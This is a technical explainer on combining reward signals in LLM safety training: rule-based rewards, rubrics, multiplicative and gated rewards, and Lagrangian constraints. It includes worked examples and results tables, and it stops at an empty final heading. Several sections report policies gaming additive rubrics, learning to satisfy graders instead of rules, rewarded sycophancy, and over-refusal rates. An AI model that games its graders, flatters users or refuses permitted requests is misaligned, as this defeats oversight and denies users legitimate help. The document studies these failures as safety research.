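To fit the weights, the researchers need replies whose correct order is already known. They prompt a model trained only to be helpful to write four replies to each request. When the request calls for a hard refusal, the four are a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules, a moderation model and other filters check each reply for the intended traits, and the model writes a new reply if any are missing. The policy determines the order, so no one has to compare the replies. The researchers also use the ideal replies for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

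For every pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the hinge loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once *a* leads by at least 1 point, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows and never reaches zero. Fitting changes only the weights and leaves the learned reward fixed.

Because the loss uses the total reward, the fitted weights depend on the reward model's existing scores. If it scores disallowed answers much higher than acceptable ones, the weights have to be large enough to reverse that ranking. If it already ranks the replies correctly by a wide enough margin, the rules don't need to add anything. The rule points are therefore scaled to that reward model, and a developer who replaces it would have to fit the weights again.

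Fitting about twenty weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers used thousands of prompts but found that about 300 per response type were enough for a low error rate. They also added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and set it as high as they could without increasing ranking errors on held-out data.

### A worked example

The learned rewards in this example are invented. A user asks for malware, and the policy produces three replies. The first is a perfect refusal and gets a learned reward of 0.5. The second also refuses but cites a company policy, which is a minor flaw under the rules. The reward model gives it 1.0 because its explanation is fuller. The third provides the malware and gets 2.0.

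The rule points come from a test in which Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand. An ideal reply gets 1, an acceptable reply 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1. A judgmental refusal would count as unacceptable. The table shows the effect of multiplying these weights by different factors, assuming that the grader is certain of every class.

| Reply | Learned reward only | Weights × 1 | Weights × 2.25 | Weights × 10 |
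|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 10.5 |
| Refusal citing a policy | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 4.33 |
| Disallowed answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.25 | −8.0 |
| Hinge loss, summed over three pairs | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original weights, the order is already correct, but the margins are too small. The perfect refusal scores 0.17 above the flawed one, for a loss of 0.83, and 0.5 above the disallowed answer, for a loss of 0.5. The flawed refusal scores 0.33 above the disallowed answer, for a loss of 0.67. The total loss is 2.0. Multiplying the weights by 2.25 is just enough to bring it to zero, and multiplying them by 10 makes the margins much wider without reducing the loss further.

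### Why a larger weight has a cost

The factor of 10 ranks the answers correctly by a wide margin, but it also multiplies the effect of the grader's uncertainty on the reward. Suppose the policy writes two good answers to a safe question. The grader gives the first a 95% chance of being ideal and a 5% chance of being merely acceptable, and gives the second 85% and 15%. This difference adds 0.07 points to the first answer's lead under the original weights and 0.67 under weights ten times as large. If the reward model scores the second answer 0.5 higher because it is more useful, the second answer has the higher total reward under the original weights, but the first does under the larger ones.

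Mislabeling a prompt also matters, because the response type determines which rules apply. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, an automatic labeler assigned these types, and people agreed with it on 90% of the prompts it marked for hard refusal. So on roughly 250 of the 2,537 training prompts with that label, the rules rewarded a response type that people had not chosen. If one of these prompts is safe, the rules still treat a full answer as unacceptable, and with the original weights they give a perfect refusal 1.33 more points. If the reward model scores the answer 2 points higher, the answer still gets the higher total. With weights ten times as large, the refusal gets 13.3 more rule points and therefore the higher total.

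Larger rewards also make the drift penalty relatively weaker, so the policy can move further towards replies that the grader scores highly, including those it overrates.

The researchers tested both sets of hand-set weights on a medium-sized policy. The percentages below come from the grader. "Ideal refusal style" is the share of hard-refusal prompts to which the policy replied in the ideal form.

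| Training signal | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights × 1 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Human safety data, no rules | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |

These figures come from an appendix table whose headings for the two middle rates appear to be swapped. As printed, the table would mean that the policy trained on human safety data wrote unsafe content a quarter of the time and almost never over-refused. That contradicts the results for the larger policy and the researchers' description of the hand-set test.

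The tenfold increase made the policy slightly safer and slightly more likely to over-refuse, but it affected style most. This fits the worked example, where the original weights scored a perfect refusal only slightly above a flawed one. Of the three rule-based versions, the one with fitted weights over-refused least and had the best style, but it was also the least safe. One possible reason is that the hinge loss treats all kinds of ranking error alike. Ranking a disallowed answer 1 point above a flawed refusal adds the same loss as ranking a flawed refusal 1 point above a perfect one, although most developers would consider the first error far worse.

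Hand-set weights therefore remain a reasonable choice, and recent work still uses them. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Mu and colleagues but assigns points directly. On a sensitive but legitimate request, a safe reply earns 0.5 for safety, and complying earns another 1.0. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for making AI agents safer, fixed weights did about as well as weights that a language model chose for each task. Fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point in either direction.

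### What the rules changed in OpenAI's models

For the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three policies comparable in size to GPT-4. Members of the research team then judged the policies' replies without knowing which policy had produced each one. The prompts included 283 requests that the policies should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

| Training signal | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
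|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained with the rule-based reward gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the helpful-only policy, and its over-refusal rate was about 1 percentage point higher. The policy trained on human safety data gave even fewer unsafe replies but over-refused far more often. The rule-based policy ranks first on the researchers' combined score, which weights the two rates equally. A developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe content could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human data.

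The safety column probably understates the differences between the policies. Its standard errors suggest that the researchers calculated the rates over all the prompts, most of which were safe and unlikely to produce harmful replies. They also tested the policies on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7% of the helpful-only policy's replies as safe, compared with 98.8% for the policy trained on human safety data and 95.2% for the policy trained with the rule-based reward. The rule-based policy was safer than the helpful-only one, but it produced unsafe content about four times as often as the policy trained on human safety data.

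These external checks matter because the researchers' automatic evaluation uses the same grader as the training. For the evaluation, the researchers converted the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no answers, left out the fitted weights, and used new prompts. But if the grader consistently mistook some kind of bad reply for a good one, the policy could still learn to produce it, and the evaluation would count it as a success. It is somewhat reassuring that the human judges ranked the three policies in the same order on both measures.

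A later protocol, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), makes this problem easier to detect. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger model from a different family both score the policy on unfamiliar types of prompts, and the protocol tracks how often the training grader accepts a criterion that the stronger model rejects. If that share rises during training, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the grader instead of the rule. The stronger model can be wrong too, but it is less likely to share all of the training grader's mistakes.

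The rule-based policy was also fine-tuned on the synthetic ideal replies, so the rule term may not explain all of its results. An ablation on the medium-sized policy helps separate the two effects. After supervised fine-tuning on these replies, the policy refused in the ideal style 56.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the rule term raised this rate to 76.7%. Reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness reward reduced it to zero, because the reward model did not favor the ideal style.

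The learned reward may also contribute something on safety prompts. When the researchers used only the rule reward on those prompts, the share of safe requests that the policy answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, while the safety rate barely changed. The drop is only slightly larger than the measurement uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that the two terms complement each other.

### Rules on top of an over-cautious reward model

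A rule term can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added theirs to the repaired version of the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of safe requests that the medium-sized policy answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%. But its rate of safe replies fell from 99.3% to 96.2%, and the share of refusals in the ideal style fell from 93.8% to 83.5%.

The safety term thus made this policy somewhat less safe. That makes sense because the rules rank full answers above refusals on safe requests. The policy lost a general pressure to refuse, which had also kept it from complying with some harmful requests. This is a good trade if over-refusal is the main problem, but adding a rule-based safety term may not improve every measure of safety.

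The researchers repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. They report that the rules made the policy safer and reduced over-refusals by about 10 percentage points. The appendix figures for this comparison match that description only if the two doubtful column headings are correct as printed, but the other policies' figures make sense only with the headings swapped, so the size of each change is uncertain.

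Neither case required changing the existing labels. The rule term lowers the policy's reward each time the policy refuses a safe request during training.

### How good the grader has to be

The quality of the rule reward depends heavily on the grader. Mu and colleagues compared graders of four sizes, with the medium one trained on about 0.5% of the compute used for the largest. They measured how accurately each grader judged the propositions and how often the total reward, after fitting, ranked a worse reply above the ideal one.

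| Grader size | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the extra-small grader, whose answers were wrong more often than right, supported a fairly good ranking of refusals. This is possible because the fitting uses the grader's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers. A grader that answers yes to every statement can still assign yes a higher probability when the statement is true, and the fitted weights can use that difference.

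Recognizing a good answer to a safe request was much harder. Even the largest grader was least accurate at judging whether a reply fully complied with the request, at 82.9%. The trained policy's safety stayed about the same with every grader, but it over-refused less as the grader improved. Its refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes, and good again with the largest. The researchers think that a small grader mostly teaches the policy to refuse, which it learns to do well, while a somewhat better grader teaches it to refuse less often but can't yet convey the right style. A developer who uses a smaller grader and measures only safety could easily miss these problems.

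Using a grader's probabilities also affects how much each criterion counts. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a grader can correctly separate satisfied from unsatisfied criteria but separate some much more widely than others. For example, it might give "contains an apology" 0.95 when true and 0.05 when false, but give "is judgmental" only 0.70 and 0.40. With equal weights, an apology then changes the reward by 0.9 points and judgmental language by 0.3. Fitting the weights can compensate for this because it uses the grader's actual probabilities. A developer who sets the weights by hand has to convert the probabilities into yes-or-no answers first to avoid the imbalance.

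### Extracting the rules from preference data

OpenAI's researchers wrote their rules from an existing policy, but a developer who wants generally better answers may have no such policy to start from. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extract the rules from preference data instead. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 pairs of replies from the UltraFeedback dataset and asked it to justify each preference. The model then turned its reasoning about each pair into explicit rules and merged the duplicates, typically leaving 1–2% of them. One of the resulting rules is to be concise and focus on the core of the question. Another is to avoid making assumptions when a request is ambiguous.

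During reinforcement learning, a small language model checks each reply against every rule and answers yes or no. The rule reward is the share of rules that the reply satisfies, rescaled before it is added to the learned reward:

total reward = learned reward + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 − drift penalty

Wang and Xiong chose the two constants to give the rule reward a range similar to the learned reward's. Subtracting 7.5 doesn't change the advantages, but multiplying by 10 does. Suppose one reply satisfies 80% of the rules and another satisfies 60%, but the reward model scores the second 1 point higher. Without the factor of 10, the first reply's lead on the rules is only 0.2 points, so the second has the higher total. Multiplying by 10 raises that lead to 2 points, which gives the first reply the higher total.

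Which reply scores higher is especially important here because the researchers used GRPO with only two replies per prompt. Their version divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the two replies get equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size, however large the gap between their scores. Apart from the drift penalty, the rules can affect the update only by changing which reply scores higher.

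The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. After a correction for length, the model trained with rules won 21.6% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the same training without rules and 16.8% for the best baseline, which used different settings to control length. Wang and Xiong report the improvement over that baseline as a 28.6% relative gain. The gain was smaller on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, where the rules raised the win rate against the starting model from 75.9% to 77.2%.

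It is hard to say how much of this comes from the extracted rules themselves. In the final version, the checker counts a rule as satisfied only if the reply is also concise, so a reply it classifies as too long could lose all 10 rule points. This gives conciseness far more weight than any other rule. Without the conciseness requirement, the rescaling, or both, the length-corrected win rate fell to between 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best baseline. The labels in the results table don't match the text, so it is unclear which change had which effect. The benchmark's length correction may also favor a method that keeps replies short.

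The evidence on reward hacking has a similar limitation. Wang and Xiong trained the models for two passes through the data and looked for a point where quality began to fall. On UltraFeedback, the ordinary baseline and one with a length penalty began to decline after step 52, while the model trained with rules stayed about level. The baseline with length-control settings also stayed about level, so rules were not necessary to prevent the decline. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with rules finished about 5 percentage points ahead of all the baselines. But each test used only 128 prompts, and at a win rate near 20%, the standard error of a single result is about 3.5 points.

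The two rewards may also not have been fully independent, because the learned reward and the rules both came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences were generated by a language model. The rules may still help, because a yes-or-no check leaves the policy less room to exploit small quirks in a learned score. But they can't correct a mistake that runs through the preference data, because DeepSeek-R1 would have tried to justify that mistake too.

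### Rubrics written for each prompt

Much of the work in 2026 uses rubrics written for individual prompts rather than one set of rules for all prompts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists combining reward-model scores with rule-based rewards as a separate line of research. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related method in which a prompted language model, rather than a trained reward model, gives the overall score.

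Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, and another writes small programs to check exact requirements such as word limits. Each reply then gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. The rubric score, s_r, is the weighted share of criteria that a grader considers met. The program score, s_c, is the share of programmed checks that the reply passes, and the overall score, s_g, is the language model's general verdict. If a prompt has programmed checks, the reward is

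R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

If it has none, s_c drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. With α = 1, each score has a mixture weight of one third when s_c is included and one half when it is not. So if a prompt's only exact requirement is a word limit, that single check has as much weight as the entire rubric.

Weng and colleagues tested how well the combined reward picks the better reply on RewardBench v2, a standard benchmark for reward models. A language model acting as a plain judge scored 80.0, and the combined reward built on the same model scored 85.1. The largest gain was on following precise instructions, from 61.8 to 71.0, where programmed checks should help most. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward improved four policies by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. Those figures compare each policy with itself before training, so they include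 gains that training on a single score might also have produced.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) go further and replace the learned reward entirely with rules. They converted Anthropic's January 2026 constitution into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored replies on each item and also ranked the replies under the constitution. The researchers then fitted item weights that reproduced the model's rankings. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the problem and reverse it by changing that item's weight, and the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

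Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to a ranking derived from a written policy, while Gaebler and colleagues fitted theirs to a model's preferences, and the weights reproduced a bias in those preferences. Separate items make such a bias easier to find, but they don't remove conflicts between goals. When the researchers increased the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became both more helpful and more harmful. They trained these models on the highest-scoring replies from a fixed set, without reinforcement learning, so the models had less opportunity to find new ways to exploit the reward.

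When a reward adds up separate scores, a policy trained with reinforcement learning can exploit the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost points by meeting easier ones. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the correct drug dose and 1 point for each of six minor criteria, such as a clear structure and a polite tone. A reply with the wrong dose that meets all six minor criteria scores 6 out of 11. A reply with the correct dose that meets none of them scores 5, so the policy learns to prefer the wrong answer. Raising the weight on the dose to 7 would fix this case, but the required weight depends on how many easy points are available, which varies from prompt to prompt. The paper discusses one alternative, grouping criteria so that a reply earns their points only if it meets all of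 them.

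## Multiplying, gating and constraining rewards instead of adding them

As the medical rubric example shows, adding rewards lets a policy make up for a low score on one signal with a high score on another. The weights determine how large a gain on one signal offsets a given drop in another, and that ratio stays the same however low the second score falls.

Suppose a user asks a question that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. Graders give each reply a helpfulness score, h, and a safety score, s, both between 0 and 1. The table shows invented scores for four possible replies.

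| Reply | h | s | h + s | 3h + s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, the partial answer and the borderline answer tie. Tripling the weight on helpfulness puts the unsafe answer 0.2 points above the partial one. The borderline answer still scores highest, but if the policy samples only the other three answers, the update favors the unsafe one. With a helpfulness weight above 7, the unsafe answer scores highest.

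A developer can avoid this by giving safety the larger weight. Under h + 2s, the partial answer gets 2.6, the borderline answer 2.3, the refusal 2.1 and the unsafe answer 1.0, which is probably the order most developers would want. Any safety weight between 1 and about 2.7 produces this order, but at 3 the refusal scores higher than the borderline answer. The calculation also depends on helpfulness having a maximum. A reward model's score usually has none, so whatever the weight, a reply could in principle score high enough on helpfulness to make up for being unsafe.

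*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes both problems in practice. Its method trains models that process images and text to ask clarifying questions before answering risky requests. The reward adds scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency, and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. An efficiency term borrowed from earlier work discouraged the model from asking for clarification in risky cases. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers kept the sum but made the safety weight much larger.

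### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied rewards instead of adding them in the safety training of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked poorly for dual-use requests, which seek information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical request but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

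The newer method, safe-completion training, scores what the reply contains. One reward model rates safety from 0, for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy, to 1, for full compliance. Another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Before reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer directly, to answer at a high level without operational detail, or to refuse and offer alternatives.

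Under this formula, extra helpfulness raises the reward in proportion to the reply's safety score, s. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward of a fully safe reply, 0.07 when s is 0.7, and nothing when s is 0. Rescaling either score multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the ranking of the replies stays the same. A developer therefore doesn't need to find a weight that keeps the unsafe answer from getting the highest reward.

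But multiplying graded scores still trades safety against helpfulness. In the example, the borderline answer beats the safe partial answer by 0.63 to 0.60, because it is 50% more helpful and only 30% less safe. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness within strict safety constraints. The formula would enforce a strict constraint only if every violation scored 0, but their safety model gives minor violations intermediate scores. A developer can penalize violations more heavily by raising the safety score to a power. With h × s², the borderline answer falls to 0.44 and the partial answer stays at 0.60.

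Multiplying rewards also requires scores with a meaningful zero. If the helpfulness model added 1 to every score, the product would be 1.6 for the partial answer and 1.33 for the borderline answer, reversing their order. The same shift would not change the order under a sum. Reward models fitted only to comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so developers have to put these models' scores on a fixed scale before multiplying them.

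Another weakness of multiplying rewards is that a bare refusal scores only slightly higher than a dangerous answer, 0.10 versus 0 in the example. This matters when the policy can't predict how the safety model will score a reply. Suppose a full answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1 on both measures and a 30% chance of scoring 0 on safety. Its average reward is 0.7, more than the 0.6 for the safe partial answer, so training favors the full answer despite the risk. Credit for indirect helpfulness reduces this problem. If a refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives scores 0.5 on helpfulness, the gap between its reward and that of an unsafe answer is much larger.

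### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they used a training setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and changed only the safety training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differ in architecture, data and general capability.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded four replies to each. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale of 1 to 4. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

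The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. The grader gives 1 point to a hard refusal and more to one that educates the user or offers alternatives, and the training reward already favors similar replies. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so the averages for two models may cover replies to different prompts.

A separate human evaluation avoids some of these problems. It used 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and the reviewers relied on their own judgment of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

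| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures exclude ties. The share of replies in the lowest safety category fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% in the production pair. Average safety ratings rose less, from 2.51 to 2.57 and from 2.46 to 2.59 on a scale of 0 to 3, though both increases were statistically significant.

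Unsafe replies also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was the same under both methods, and helpfulness rose by about half a point. One would expect milder failures from a reward that penalizes severe violations more than minor ones.

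However, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. Even in the controlled pair, the supervised examples and the reward both changed, and the researchers don't report a run that added the scores instead. The results are good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the scores works better than a well-chosen sum.

### Switching between reward models

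A gate uses one score to decide whether another counts. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models of that name, describes an early example. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model had trouble learning both when to follow instructions and when to refuse. During reinforcement learning, it combined their scores, R_h and R_s, as follows:

- reward = R_s, if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt or R_s is below 0.15
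- reward = R_h, otherwise

The researchers had tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe replies. For all other prompts, the threshold of 0.15 was the only check on safety. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe replies fell below it. If the prompt was untagged, an unsafe reply above the threshold received only a helpfulness score.

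The scores of the four replies depend heavily on the tag. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so the partial answer and the bare refusal tie at 1 and the policy has no reason to prefer the more useful reply. On an untagged prompt, the unsafe answer gets 0, but the borderline answer scores 0.9 against the partial answer's 0.6. This margin is much wider than under the product because extra safety above the threshold adds no reward.

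This gate can also give an unsafe reply a higher reward than a safe one, because it puts the outputs of two models on one scale. A reply with a safety score of 0.14 fails the gate and gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 passes and gets 0.1.

Some newer gates give failures a separate penalty. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training models that search the web, an unsafe answer gets a negative score and a safe one gets a score for how helpful it is within the policy. If the penalty were −1, the bare refusal in the example would score 1.1 points more than the unsafe answer instead of 0.1. The gamble would also no longer beat the partial answer, because a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of −1 average 0.4, which is less than the partial answer's 0.6. The method applies a separate reward to search queries, since an agent can make an unsafe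 search even if its final answer is acceptable.

The penalty for failing a gate has to be lower than any score a reply can get by passing it. *RUBAS* uses a rubric to score only agent runs that finish within the token limit, and gives all others −0.5. It also subtracts 0.6 from a finished run whose final response contains no reasoning. A finished run with a rubric score of 0 and no reasoning would get −0.6, which is lower than the −0.5 for running out of tokens.

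*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* has a similar gap. Its models look up safety rules before they answer, and to prevent fabrication, a reply that invents a rule and presents it as retrieved gets a total reward of 0. But each faulty retrieval subtracts 0.4 points, so an unsafe reply after one faulty retrieval gets −0.4, which is lower than the reward for a fabricated lookup.

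### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Gates are also useful when one signal is much easier to satisfy than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, describe a conditioned reward, in which an easy reward r_k counts only if a harder one, r_l, reaches a threshold t:

- r_k keeps its value, if r_l ≥ t
- r_k = 0, otherwise

They tested this on mathematics problems with two rewards that a program can check. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). With this sum, a short wrong answer gets 1 point, the same as a long correct one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell at first.

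One remedy is to give correctness a larger relative weight. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight lowered from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the share of responses that exceeded the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

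One likely reason is that on hard problems, all the responses in a group are often wrong. Their rewards then differ only by length, so even a small length weight pushes the policy towards shorter responses. When the length reward depends on a correct answer, all the wrong responses get 0, and the group has no effect on the update.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with equal weights. GDPO, the researchers' own variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. The last column is the simple average of the accuracies on the paper's five benchmarks.

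| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Conditioning shifted priority from length to correctness, as intended. With GRPO, however, accuracy rose on AIME but fell by about 1 percentage point on three of the other four benchmarks, so average accuracy didn't change. Conditioning raised the average only when combined with GDPO. Conditioning also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, which hadn't happened with the separate reward.

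Some easy rewards don't need a gate. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues made the length reward depend on passing every test, then added an unconditional reward for code that runs without errors. The share of faulty programs fell on all four benchmarks with both GDPO and GRPO. The share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points with GDPO but rose on three of the four benchmarks with GRPO. A strict threshold also has a drawback, because a policy that rarely passes every test rarely earns the length reward and so gets little training in being brief.

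### Raising the weight while a limit is broken

A developer can set a limit on harm and let training adjust the weight on safety, instead of choosing that weight directly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to language model training with human comparisons. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each reply safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

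The researchers trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means a more harmful reply. The cost model's loss has the usual term for comparisons and another that pushes unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it. Its zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone could not establish. The policy's goal is then

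maximize the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. A number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, converts the limit into a penalty. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the policy trains on

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

and after each policy update, λ changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average C + d)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. While the average cost is above the limit, the last term is positive and λ rises. Once the average falls below the limit, λ falls.

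In the last two of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at −3 and α at 0.04. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. The logarithm of λ then rises by 0.08, so λ becomes 1.08. This raises the cost's share of the combined weight from 50% to 52%, and many such steps can change the balance considerably.

To apply this method to the four replies, let the cost be 1 − s. The table shows h − λ(1 − s) at several values of λ. It leaves out the division by 1 + λ, which doesn't affect the ranking.

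| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe full answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At any moment, the policy is still training on a weighted sum, but the weight λ changes with the policy's behavior. If the limit on average cost is 0.1, the most helpful policy gives the borderline answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise. Its average helpfulness is 0.7, and λ settles near 1, where the two answers score equally.

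The limit therefore restricts how often the policy gives borderline answers, without ruling them out. A policy that gave the unsafe answer 10% of the time and the partial answer 90% of the time would also satisfy it. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every reply, but switched to the average because a guarantee for every reply is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. The average also covers all training prompts, so very safe replies to ordinary questions can offset unsafe replies to dangerous ones.

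The share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness. But the multiplier was only one part of this process, since each round also brought new human labels, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in earlier versions.

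A more specific test compared the first-round policy, trained with an adaptive multiplier, with policies trained on R − νC at fixed weights ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, as judge, still preferred the adaptive policy on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the multiplier λ settles at some value, a fixed weight of the same size should in theory have a similar optimum. The advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or from finding a value between those tested.

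The multiplier also responds only to the cost model's scores. That model correctly classified 95.6% of test replies as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. If it misses a type of harm, the average cost can stay within the limit while that harm becomes more common. A stricter limit leaves some margin for error, but a policy may meet it by making safe replies even safer.

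*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later adapted the constraint to DPO. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the same multiplier update to models that process images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returned to a fixed penalty.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two attempts to fix the weakness of limiting only the average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the safety limit. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a good average is not enough. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a reply. A developer can change the balance without retraining, but has to apply the method whenever the model is used.

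### Comparing the combination functions

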